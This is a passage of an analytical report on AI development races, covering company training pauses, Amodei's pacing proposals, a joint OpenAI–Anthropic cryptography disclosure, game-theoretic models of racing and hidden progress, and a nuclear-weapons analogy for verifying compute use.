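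This is encouraging but weak evidence. Each company had a security failure to fix, which is enough to explain why it stopped. Both pauses were short and covered only part of the training. Competitors apparently learned of Anthropic's pause only after it was over, so while it lasted they could neither exploit it nor be reassured by it.

Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement for the pauses, but Altman attributed OpenAI's pause to the break-in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions.

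### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay arguing that AI companies should already be improving their models more slowly. He had long hoped to start a "race to the top", in which a careful, successful company puts pressure on others to match its safety work. He now thought AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer that spending more on safety was no longer enough.

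His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would then work together to control the pace of development. The United States would also seek to coordinate with China on safety, while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and has since begun working with outside evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the government and leading AI companies, recommended similar steps across the industry.

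The evaluators address the problem that Clark and Favaro identified. An outsider working inside a company could notice a large undeclared training run. But a rival would have to trust the evaluator's word, and could be confident about the whole industry only if every serious competitor let evaluators in too.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would set a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement. He still considered stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable. The essay also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026)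 reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

The training delay matters more for the race than the pause in releases does, because a developer can keep improving models it does not release. A speed limit would in principle apply to this hidden work too.

Such a limit would be difficult to write into law because there is no settled way to measure the speed of AI progress. In July, Anthropic revised its threshold for a doubled pace, noting that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". METR's figure for Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method, so a company could be well within a legal limit by one method and far over it by another. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

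Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but rejects the strategy behind it. Amodei concedes that Anthropic influences other companies most when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and another towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks the first race does not justify the second, because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate.

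### Capture, China and self-restraint

David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. On this view, Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that Anthropic can easily follow and its smaller competitors cannot. Amodei replied in August that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and exempt smaller ones. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) insists that the signatories he knows are sincere.

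Sincere people can still support rules that benefit their employers, so the rules are a better guide than their supporters' sincerity. A speed limit on the most advanced models would mainly restrict Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which does not fit the usual picture of large firms using rules to burden small ones. It could still favour whichever company was ahead when it took effect, because competitors would find it harder to overtake. Sacks's charge is stronger against a testing agency with long queues, because a large company can wait longer than a start-up.

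Sacks also argues that American rules would handicap the United States because China would not adopt them. The replication lag gives a rough estimate of how long American developers could pause without losing their lead. If open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, are four to seven months behind, the leading American developers could all stop for several weeks and still be ahead. Followers that rely on distillation would also have fewer new models to copy. A joint pause of a year would probably use up the whole lead unless China took part. Amodei accepts part of Sacks's argument, which is why he wants chip restrictions to continue, but he thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

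A different criticism is that the companies are asking the government to stop them from doing something they could stop themselves. They usually answer that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each does best by carrying on while the others stop, so nobody stops. Signatories of the July statement blamed "intense competitive pressure".

This answer is persuasive for a long halt by one company, but much less so for smaller steps. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training that summer, and no rival is known to have overtaken either of them as a result. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that Anthropic could have made alone with little disadvantage to itself, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They add that a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for regulation. Amodei's proposed law partly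 answers that criticism.

Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, compared the competition to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The comparison is also a reason not to leave slowing down to the companies, because the project continued after Germany turned out to pose no nuclear threat.

### The cryptography statement of 5 December

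In December OpenAI and Anthropic together showed restraint over weaknesses their researchers had separately found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers were testing unreleased models at the time. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve without a secret key. A flaw in the mathematics can make these problems easier to solve, which could let an attacker read private messages or forge digital signatures.

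Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They limited access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

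The statement followed a confusing week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending* that Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the newer standards on 30 November. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Two days after the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call, while the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. By 5 December, the companies and the government had good reason to give a single, calmer account.

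The companies also gave up little by holding back, because neither could easily sell a way to break encryption. Publishing one would have brought scientific credit but endangered their own systems and customers. They could still get most of that credit by announcing that their models had made the discovery. Security researchers also had a long-established custom of reporting serious flaws privately and allowing time for repairs before publishing them, so neither company had to invent a rule or trust the other to follow a new one.

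Anthropic publishes some results of this kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which it published in July 2026, describes two attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of the most widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic appears to decide whether to publish based on how much an attacker could do with the information, so it would probably have withheld the later findings even if OpenAI had found nothing.

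It is therefore unclear how much the matching discoveries contributed. They may have made a joint announcement easier, because neither company could claim sole credit and each knew that staying silent would not keep the weakness secret indefinitely. But the companies have not revealed which of them made the discovery first or when each learned of the other's, so outsiders cannot tell whether either held back because the other did.

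The discoveries did make both companies speed up their defensive work. They had expected to take several years to move their systems to the newer standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. One reason they gave was that "American labs are not the only research labs". As in pre-emptive racing, they were speeding up because others could soon find the same weaknesses, but here moving faster does not threaten anyone, and replacements for the vulnerable cryptography already exist.

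The same arrangement could work for other discoveries that are worth more to attackers than to customers, such as a new way to make a biological weapon. It is much less likely to work for a model that is better at writing software, because a company loses revenue every month it holds the model back and there is no flaw to repair. Even with the cryptographic weaknesses, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to keep the findings secret but did not promise to stop using or improving the models that found them.

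## A mathematical model of two developers who can hide their progress

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange and use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to study why companies that would all rather slow down might fail to do so. Their second model, published eight weeks later in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), allows for AI systems that a company has built but its rivals cannot yet see.

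### Two firms and a rising safety level

In the September model, two firms develop AI. At every moment, each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so one unit of time at full speed adds one unit of capability.

Safety, meaning both technical research and society's preparations, advances at a steady rate g, which is slower than full speed and which neither firm controls. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the safety level. Once that firm moves above it, a disaster may strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard measures how likely this is. At a hazard of 0.9, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is about 59 per cent. Even during a pause, the leader's existing systems remain risky until safety catches up.

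Each firm's profit depends on both firms' capabilities:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm's profit is multiplied by e² (about 7.4) when its own capability rises by one unit and divided by e (about 2.7) when its rival's does. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. A discount rate, r, makes later profits count for less.

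The firms in the model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

### Racing, pacing or either

An equilibrium is a pair of plans from which neither firm would gain by departing alone. The model has two important ones. In the first, both firms race forever. In the second, they pace, which here means that once they are level with safety they both advance at speed g and stay there. The hazard determines which of these can exist:

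| Hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

If the danger grows as the leader moves further above safety, the table applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

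The cutoffs come from weighing lost profit growth against avoided danger. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α, or 1, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. A hazard below 0.5 is therefore not worth avoiding even if both firms slow down, while a hazard above 1 makes it worthwhile for a leader to slow down even when its rival is racing.

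In the middle range both firms would be better off pacing. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3:

value of pacing = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) = 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 0.4

value of racing = 1 ÷ (r + hazard − (α − β)) = 1 ÷ (3 + 0.9 − 1) ≈ 0.345

These figures give all of a firm's future profits as a multiple of its current profit rate, after allowing for discounting and the chance of disaster. Pacing is worth about 16 per cent more to each firm than racing, but neither can bring it about alone. If two level firms are racing and one slows down, the other takes the lead and keeps racing, so the danger stays the same and the slower firm loses ground.

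A firm that is already ahead has slightly more influence, because it can keep the whole industry safe until its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is level with safety and 0.1 units ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to speed g, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, slowing is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing throughout. If the rival instead joined it in pacing, slowing would be worth about 0.37. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

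Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms have less growth to gain by outrunning safety. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a hazard of 0.6 would move from the middle range into the range where only pacing survives. Greater patience also helps if the danger grows with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the higher risks later in a race.

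### Adding a deployment lag

So far, each firm has been able to see its rival's progress immediately. In the last part of the September paper, each firm keeps a new system hidden for a fixed time L before releasing it, so each knows only how capable its rival was L units of time ago. This deployment lag corresponds to the gap between developers' internal and public models.

Two firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race when the other does. Each advances at speed g as long as everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing, and races at speed 1 forever once it sees anything else. A longer lag L weakens this threat, because a cheating firm can race for L units of time before its rival notices. It gains a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps because both firms then race at the same speed.

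The value of cheating at a hazard of 0.9 can be worked out in four steps, starting when the cheating firm releases its first faster system:

1. The rival notices and starts racing at once, but its own faster systems take another L to reach the market. Until then the cheating firm's profits grow at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Discounting and danger together reduce their value at 3 + 0.9 = 3.9, so the value falls at a net rate of 2.4.
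2. Once the rival's faster systems are out, the cheating firm's profits grow at only 2 − 1 = 1, and their value falls at a net rate of 2.9.
3. Let x = e^(−2.4L), the fraction of the starting value that remains when the rival's faster systems appear. Cheating is then worth (1 − x) ÷ 2.4 + x ÷ 2.9.
4. Pacing is worth 0.4. Cheating is worth the same when x is about 0.232, which gives L ≈ 0.61.

Pacing therefore survives only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the two net rates are 2.1 and 2.6, x is about 0.832, and the longest lag that works is only about 0.09. The value of cheating rises with the lag in both cases:

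| Deployment lag | Value of cheating at hazard 0.6 | Value of cheating at hazard 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.385 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 0.402 | 0.360 |
| 0.3 | 0.427 | 0.382 |
| 1 | 0.465 | 0.410 |

Firms can tolerate more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because the cheating firm is exposed to the disaster too and a higher hazard reduces what it can gain. At a hazard of 0.6 the arrangement is fragile. A lag of 0.09 gives the cheating firm a lead that raises its later profits by less than 5 per cent, and any longer lag makes cheating worthwhile.

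A time unit in the model is the time a firm needs to add one unit of capability at full speed. It has no fixed length in months or years, and no obvious length fits the example's numbers. If a unit were a year, firms with a discount rate of 3 would value next year's profits at 5 per cent of today's. If it were 30 years, the discount rate would be a more normal 10 per cent a year, but two racing firms would take 30 years to increase their profits 2.7 times, which is far too slow for AI. The example is therefore useful mainly for comparison, and it shows that the more dangerous technology allows a lag about seven times as long.

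The lag matters only between the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot be sustained however short the lag is, and at or above the upper cutoff, it can be sustained however long the lag is. Racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so openness can make pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

The prisoner's dilemma that developers often cite fits this model when the hazard is in the middle range and the lag is too long. With a shorter lag, racing is a coordination failure, because a firm that expected its rival to pace would do best to pace too. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside the company. At a hazard of 0.6, cutting the lag from 0.3 to 0.05 would make pacing sustainable.

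In the model, hidden systems earn nothing and endanger nobody until their owner releases them, whereas real AI companies use unreleased systems to build better ones. If hidden systems sped up research, a cheating firm would gain a bigger lead, which would make pacing harder. But if unreleased systems were also dangerous, the danger would reach the cheating firm sooner, which would make cheating less attractive. The model also assumes a fixed lag that is the same for both firms, but a real developer can keep a system hidden for longer.

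The threat to race forever is another weak point. It deters cheating in the model because each firm eventually sees exactly how fast its rival was going, but a real developer might mistake a rival's lucky discovery for cheating and start a race that neither side wanted.

### Waiting for the other firm to stop

Fudenberg and Koh's July paper also finds that slow news about rivals encourages racing. In its model, each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, a firm that stops first loses too much ground before its rival responds, so both may race until a disaster occurs. If the delay is short enough, both firms eventually stop, though each would prefer the other to stop first.

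Openness can still do harm if the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be irrational and never stop, whatever its rival does. In one of their examples, a firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay before a firm sees that its rival has stopped is more than about 2.3 time units, two rational firms can still agree to stop together, because waiting for proof would take too long. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units.

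A small improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse before a larger one makes them better. In this example, this happens only because trust is very low. This risk is a reason to combine better monitoring with clear promises about how each firm will respond to the other.

### When knowing more makes rivals take more risks

An older model reaches a gloomier conclusion. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) consider several teams trying to build the first powerful AI, each of which can speed up by taking fewer safety precautions. They find that danger increases when the teams know more about one another's capabilities, or even about their own, and when they are more hostile to one another.

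Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, explain why. They model two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding a disaster if that state wins. Every unit of safety takes one unit off its performance. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best performer always wins. In that case, a leader who can see its rival's capability knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay in front:

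leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Enmity measures how much worse a developer considers a rival's safe victory than its own. If the rival's safe victory is worth half as much to it as its own, enmity is 0.5. At that level, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster. With an advantage of 0.5 or more, it chooses to be completely safe. Public information therefore makes developers more cautious when one is far ahead, but reckless when they are close.

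The result changes if luck also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues add a measure of decisiveness, which is how reliably better performance leads to victory:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead in performance))

At a decisiveness of 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state only a 52 per cent chance of winning, so cutting corners gains it very little. At a decisiveness of 50, the same lead gives it a 99 per cent chance. In the plotted case, public information, where rivals know each other's capabilities, is more dangerous than private information, where each knows only its own, when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. The safest situation is one in which states know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'.

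*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar formula to argue that self-interest could lead countries to stop work on superintelligence. Suppose two equal countries face great technological uncertainty, and one cuts its safety level to 0.85 while the other pauses. The first country's chance of winning rises only from 50 to 54 per cent. When uncertainty is a tenth as large, it rises to 82 per cent.

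Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with two historical cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower then gave new priority to an American satellite programme he had neglected. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a comparable race. Both cases fit the theory, but each has other explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, would have had little ability to build a bomb even if they had known about its programme.

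*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some evidence, from people playing an idealised AI race. Players' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent had done earlier. That would support the worry about showing a company that it is behind, but the finding is exploratory, and two other predictions that the experimenters registered in advance did not come true.

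These models differ from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly in what rivals can see and when. In *Racing to the precipice*, each team learns its rivals' starting positions and then makes one final choice about safety. Nobody can respond to that choice, so information only helps the teams judge how much risk to take. In the September model, each firm watches what its rival does and can punish it for speeding up. An outside evaluator working inside an AI company would be more useful by reporting whether the company was keeping to an agreed pace than by publishing an exact ranking of internal models.

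Decisiveness seems fairly low in ordinary commercial competition in AI, because rivals have usually matched a new capability within months and kept their customers. This favours openness, but the case for openness would be much weaker if companies came to believe that a small lead in automated research would settle the competition for good.

### Warnings that reveal progress

A company can also reveal its progress by warning about danger. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) considers a developer with verified evidence that its system has a dangerous ability. Publishing the evidence helps defenders prepare. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind.

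Suppose speeding up reduces the rival's payoff by 4, but adds 10 if the first developer is advanced and only 2 if it is not. The rival will speed up if it thinks the developer is at least 25 per cent likely to be advanced. Confirmation of the danger might increase the reduction from 4 to 6, which raises the required chance to 50 per cent. The warning makes the rival speed up only if its news about progress outweighs its news about danger. If the developer's lead were too large to overcome, the same warning would discourage the rival from trying.

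Developers with the most valuable leads have the strongest reason to stay silent. Ding finds that paying companies to publish warnings can get more of them to come forward, but can also make rivals more likely to speed up after each warning. A regulator who looked only at the number and accuracy of the warnings would miss this second effect. A confidential reporting channel can reduce it.

Ding opens with Claude Mythos, but a case from mathematics is better evidence that rivals respond to signs of progress. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI was responding to a result that nobody had yet shown in public, although the prize was scientific credit, not a product.

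### When second place is worth nothing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents the most pessimistic of these models. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the intellectual work people can do. The first to deploy it safely takes the whole prize. A failure would be equally disastrous for both players, whoever caused it:

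payoff from deploying first = chance of safety × prize − chance of disaster × damage − cost

payoff from coming second = −chance of disaster × damage

The damage appears in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Suppose the prize is 60, the damage is 100, the cost is 10 and the chance of safety is 50 per cent. Deploying first gives an expected payoff of 30 − 50 − 10 = −30 and coming second gives −50, so a rational player deploys first even though its expected payoff is negative.

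With these numbers, deploying first beats coming second whenever the prize is above 20, but it has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 120. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". If the damage doubled to 200, the lower limit would stay at 20 and the upper limit would rise to 220, so a worse disaster would enlarge the region instead of deterring anyone. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a government that waits can expect to survive, so greater potential damage discourages a first strike.

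In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, greater danger favours restraint. The models differ because Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a player who waits will see its rival deploy. Tan's comparison omits the outcome in which neither deploys, where each would get 0, which is better than −30 or −50. Tan acknowledges that an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before a race begins, allows stable cooperation when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

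The other important assumption is that second place is worth almost nothing. If the second player received 40 per cent of the prize, the lower limit in the example would rise from 20 to 100. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the profits from AGI, along with large deposits that a developer would forfeit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. Second place in AI has been valuable so far. DeepSeek, for example, became an important developer by matching o1 four months later. AGI might be different, but that depends on the technology, which is outside the scope of the model.

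Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that the second mover can even have an advantage, so a firm may delay its launch to learn from a rival's experience. Early deployment is still a danger when the first mover gains enough, and it becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, likewise find that a state that is behind and not very capable holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

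A company's confidence in its own safety work can make the race worse. In Tan's example, if a company thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of deploying safely and its rival only 50 per cent, the reduction in expected damage alone adds 10 to the value it places on going first. The companies most worried about a disaster can therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, if they also believe they are the most careful.

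Tan expects monitoring to help early in the race, when a leader can learn from it that its rival is still far from deployment. Near the end, a lagging developer could learn that it is about to lose and respond by releasing an unsafe system first. Schelling had the same fear about disarmed nuclear powers. This part of the argument is less secure than the rest, because the equations don't model what each developer knows.

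### Many firms, copying and theft

No model here combines hidden progress with the number of companies that are actually competing. Armstrong and colleagues model several teams and find that adding teams can increase the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) identifies a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In both models, each competitor decides only once and cannot respond to the others over time. Fudenberg and Koh's July argument extends to more than two firms if each can see immediately when another stops. With a deployment lag, each additional firm is another that might cheat, and one cheating firm is enough to push capability above the safety level.

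The models also leave out copying. A cheating firm in the September model keeps its lead forever because its rival can gain capability only through its own development. If the rival could distill a released system or download its weights, the lead would shrink and the firm would gain less from cheating. Theft, however, would let a firm gain capability suddenly without a training run that evaluators could notice.

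Finally, the September model assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree about it, which real developers do not. In the worked example, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.4 would want to race even if its rival promised to pace, while a firm that puts it at 0.9 would pace if it could trust its rival to do the same. Better information about each other's progress would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how dangerous the technology is.

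## How the nuclear pattern changes when the capability is software

Japan has been able to build a nuclear weapon for decades but has not built one. An AI developer with a finished model can release it in hours and copy it in minutes, but will probably lose its lead within months. Some of these differences give a developer more reason than a state to act before a rival does, and others give it less.

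| Property | Nuclear weapons | AI models | Effect on the incentive to pre-empt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-out time | Days to years, even with an enrichment plant | Hours for a finished model, months for one not yet trained | Stronger for training, weaker for release |
| Copying | Every bomb needs new fissile material | A copy takes minutes | Mixed: leads are short, but theft is a bigger threat |
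| Hardware | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Data centres, chips and electricity | Stronger, because rivals must build early |
| Visibility | Plants are conspicuous and tests leave traces | Data centres are conspicuous, but progress inside them is not | Stronger |
| Verification | Inspectors can weigh and measure material | Inspectors can count chips but cannot easily tell what they are computing | Stronger |
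| Reversibility | Owners can dismantle plants and warheads | Developers can switch off a model on their own servers but cannot recall published weights | Slightly stronger, unless the developer publishes weights |
| Resting point | A state can keep the option unused | A developer needs income before rivals catch up | Stronger |
| Preventive attack | Several states have attacked nuclear plants | Sabotage is mostly a theory so far | Disputed |
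| Range of uses | Narrow | Very wide | Weaker, because being first is worth less |

### Break-out time

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran would have needed about 12 months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Iranian officials spoke of expanding their enrichment capacity to 200 times the permitted level once the main limits expired. Carlson warns that this would have cut the break-out time to as little as two days. If the plant starts from the same material, the time falls in proportion to its capacity:

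12 months ÷ 200 ≈ 1.8 days

Iran would still have had to build the weapon itself, but inspectors could no longer have given useful warning. Even if they had noticed the misuse immediately, Iran might have finished enriching while other governments were still discussing it. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 have made Iran's plan moot, but the same calculation applies to any very large enrichment plant.

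A developer with a finished model has no such material to produce. Anthropic switched off two models in one evening in June 2026, and planned to restore them the day after the government lifted its order. A first release normally takes longer because the developer has to test the model and find enough chips to serve customers, but a frightened developer could shorten the testing.

Short break-out times are most dangerous when the first to act can stop the other from responding, as Schelling feared among disarmed nuclear powers. Releasing a model does not stop a rival from releasing one. OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 within 23 days because it already had GPT-5.2. A developer with a finished model therefore has less reason to release first than a disarmed nuclear power has to rearm first. But a developer without one cannot respond for months, so it has a strong reason to train early.

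### Copying a model and running it

Ten simple uranium bombs need about 250 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which would have taken Iran ten years at the capacity the 2015 agreement allowed. A model's weights are a computer file. If the file is one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits, and the connection carries 10 gigabits a second, then:

8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Each copy of an AI model is as easy to make as the first, and a thief who copies the file has the finished product. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

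Easy copying weakens the incentive to pre-empt by making first place less valuable, since rivals that can steal or distill a model will soon catch up. But it also strengthens that incentive, because a developer that expects to lose its lead to theft has a reason to profit from the model while it can.

Running the copies is much harder than making them. The H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI system that can do world-class research. If a group of 16 chips could run 20 copies at once, 10,000 copies would need 8,000 chips, far fewer than training a leading model usually takes.

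Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to track advanced chips as carefully as they track enriched uranium. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. Chips also need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. This physical infrastructure is the visible, slow-to-build part of AI development, and the part most like an enrichment plant.

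### Data centres as a hedge

At the start of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects that year, about twice as much as in 2025. Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Much of this spending was for AI data centres.

Executives have openly defended building more than their companies may need. Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2024 that investing too little was a dramatically greater risk for Google than investing too much, and that the company could put any surplus to other uses. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, conceded that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but thought that building too slowly was riskier. He said that if superintelligence became possible in three years, a company that had planned for five would not be ready.

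Zuckerberg's reasoning resembles nuclear hedging, since Meta was paying early for an option it might need suddenly. But a hedging state gets little from an enrichment plant it does not need for fuel, whereas Meta can use spare chips to improve its advertising. Carlson suggests that the only visible sign of nuclear hedging may be an enrichment or reprocessing programme with no clear civil justification. That test rarely works for AI, because almost every data centre has a plausible commercial purpose. Better evidence of hedging would be a large block of chips that a company kept free for a training run it had not yet decided to start.

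Whatever their motive, companies have reason to build early because construction is slow. A company that waits for a rival's breakthrough before ordering chips and electricity may not get them for a year or more. A company that already has the capacity has less reason to panic about a rival, but its investors will expect it to use the chips profitably.

### What outsiders can see

Satellites can spot a large data centre, but its size doesn't reliably show what its owner has achieved. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) stresses that new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter as much as chips. This is partly why DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials.

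The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. American agencies might also miss an important new model design because it required no unusual construction. A government that fears missing an advance more than it fears a false alarm will tend to act on weak evidence.

Nuclear tests are easier to detect than new software capabilities. After the first Soviet test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still did not believe the result until they saw more intelligence. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, doubts that any similar evidence would reveal the first superintelligence. Its owner might not recognise it immediately either.

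In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI would be more dangerous than AGI itself. She suggests that faster and more open progress could make relations between states more stable. Miles Brundage, by contrast, sees speed as the problem, because rivalry already leads companies to neglect safety.

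OpenAI apparently reacted more calmly to Mythos than to the first Claude, which supports the case for openness but not for speed. Faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty but leave less time to correct a false alarm. It may also reduce openness, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest.

### What inspectors could check

An inspector of AI development could borrow the stock-check method that Argentina and Brazil use for uranium, and account for computing time instead:

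unexplained computing = total chip-hours − declared uses − idle time

A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator declares 65 million hours of work and the chips stand idle for 5 million, that leaves 2 million unaccounted for, less than 3 per cent of the total. But DeepSeek needed fewer than 150,000 chip-hours for the main reinforcement learning runs behind R1, so the gap could hide 13 such projects. Uranium inspectors know roughly how much material a bomb requires, but there is no fixed amount of computing at which a model becomes dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability.

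The operator could also lie about what the chips were doing. To check, inspectors might need to see code, training data or customers' work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's armed forces, but an inspector with full access to a leading AI system could learn military and commercial secrets. Governments would therefore refuse access even if both sides wanted restraint, so Vaynman and Volpe consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

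Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to check compliance without revealing so much:

- **Location:** A chip could measure how long signals take to travel to and from known places. This would locate it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country.
- **Permission:** A chip could stop working unless it regularly received an authorisation code.
- **Networks:** A chip could refuse to connect to any chip outside an approved group, which would make a secret training run harder to assemble.
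- **AI inspectors:** An AI system could examine code inside the data centre and report only whether the operator had complied.

The first three would mostly build on security features that some chips already have, though Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect them to be perfect. The fourth would address Vaynman and Volpe's objection most directly, but both sides would have to trust the inspecting system. AI Frontiers objects that such tools may not be ready by the time they are needed.

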